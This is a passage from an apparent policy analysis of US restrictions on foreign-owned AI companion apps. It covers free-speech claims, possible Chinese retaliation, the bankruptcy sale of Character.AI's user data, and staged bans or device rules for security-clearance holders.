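Users in the United States have a better First Amendment claim than the apps' foreign operators. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist political propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it in writing. Americans had a right to receive the mail even though the foreign sender might have had no right to send it. If a companion's replies count as speech, they resemble that mail. A user who publishes a character has an even simpler claim, because a person wrote the character's name, backstory and opening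 lines.

A restriction is still possible. A court that followed the reasoning of the TikTok ruling would ask whether the government was protecting data or suppressing opinions, and whether people could express themselves elsewhere. A user can publish the same character on another app, but their history with the original is harder to replace, and no court appears to have decided whether losing it burdens speech.

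### Precedent, retaliation and shelter for domestic apps

Other governments could cite an American ban when they block American chatbots. It is hard to tell how much the precedent would matter, because India blocked TikTok four years before Congress passed PAFACA, and China had already blocked many American services for years. Still, a restriction with public evidence and a right of appeal would be less useful to a censor than one based on a secret finding.

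China could respond to restrictions on a companion app by obstructing its sale. It would have few American companion apps to ban in return, because the leading American chatbots are not officially available there. In 2020, China added recommendation technology to its export controls during the first attempt to make ByteDance sell TikTok. In April 2025, a deal for TikTok's American business stalled after President Trump announced new tariffs and Beijing signaled that it would not approve the sale. China could block the transfer of a companion app's model in the same way. Talkie is much less valuable than TikTok, so Beijing may not bother, but officials should consider how a ban would affect any trade negotiations under way.

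The risk of sheltering domestic companies is more immediate, because an American companion app is already selling its users' conversations. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. State attorneys general say its data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The company proposed Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was then one day old, as the opening bidder for the app and its data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until a judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

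By early November, 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on the handling of user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine in the 48-page standard contract offered to bidders. Later that month, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. On December 2, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs the winning bidder for its app, brand and models, at over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims.

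The price is about $1.50 per American account, including the app and the models. An intelligence service could use a front company to acquire such a record cheaply, though nothing suggests that Octave is one. If Octave had been a Chinese firm, CFIUS could have reviewed the purchase, but only if someone had discovered who was behind the bid. A forced sale of Talkie would not address this kind of risk, and Talkie's former users might well move to Character.AI.

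Restricting foreign apps could also make Congress less likely to act on domestic ones, if lawmakers treat the problem as solved. There is no good evidence for or against this. A rule requiring every companion company to delete conversations before a bankruptcy sale, unless the user agrees to transfer them, would protect users of foreign and domestic apps alike.

### Ways to lower the cost

Advance notice is the simplest way to make a ban easier on users. Doubao's users had 12 days and Soulmate's had about a week, while PAFACA would give users at least 300 days between the president's report and a ban. A long wait is risky because the owner keeps receiving conversations, and people saying goodbye to a companion may confide more than usual. A government could reduce that risk by stopping new sign-ups immediately and giving existing users two or three months.

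Users also need to be able to take their data with them. Doubao kept old chats readable for three months and suggested that people take screenshots or export the text. Qwen kept no archive, and neither app let people move a character elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*. A useful export would include the transcript, the persona file and the saved facts about the user. These are mostly text, so the export is not hard to build. Even with these files, a different model would change the character's manner somewhat, which is what upset Replika's users. Exporting the history also creates a second sensitive copy, so officials should warn people before they upload it to another unfamiliar app.

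The owner's copy of past conversations matters more for security. A ban stops new conversations but leaves the owner with the earlier ones, and it may have less reason to protect them once it has lost the market. An order should require the owner to delete American users' data after the export period. An inspector can check the servers the owner discloses, but no one can be sure there are no other copies.

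Character.AI's treatment of minors is an example of a staged restriction. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access about a month later. The Spark, the Bureau's newsletter, attributes the decision to reporting about the company's bots and pressure from regulators. A government could set similar stages for a foreign owner, requiring it first to hand over a year of access logs and then to move storage and staff, with a ban if it fails to comply. Child-safety conditions need care because strict age checks may require identity documents, which would let the app link users' legal names to their private conversations.

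The least burdensome restriction would apply only to the people a foreign state would most like to reach. Congress barred TikTok from federal devices in 2022, and it could do the same for foreign-controlled companion apps. That would achieve little by itself, since few people would use a companion app on a government phone. But restrictions can also cover personal devices. In 2018, after a fitness app's public map revealed activity at military bases, the Pentagon banned location-tracking features on both government and personal devices in operational areas. A similar rule could bar clearance holders from using listed companion apps on any device.

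Such a rule would spare nearly all other users, and it would raise fewer speech problems than a national ban. It would be hard to enforce, and people who already hide their use of a companion might hide it more carefully, which would make them easier to blackmail. An amnesty for those who report past use would help. The rule would also not cover spouses and other close relatives, about 60,000 of whom may use Talkie by the earlier estimate. The government can advise these relatives, but it cannot enforce the advice by withdrawing a security clearance, because they do not hold one.
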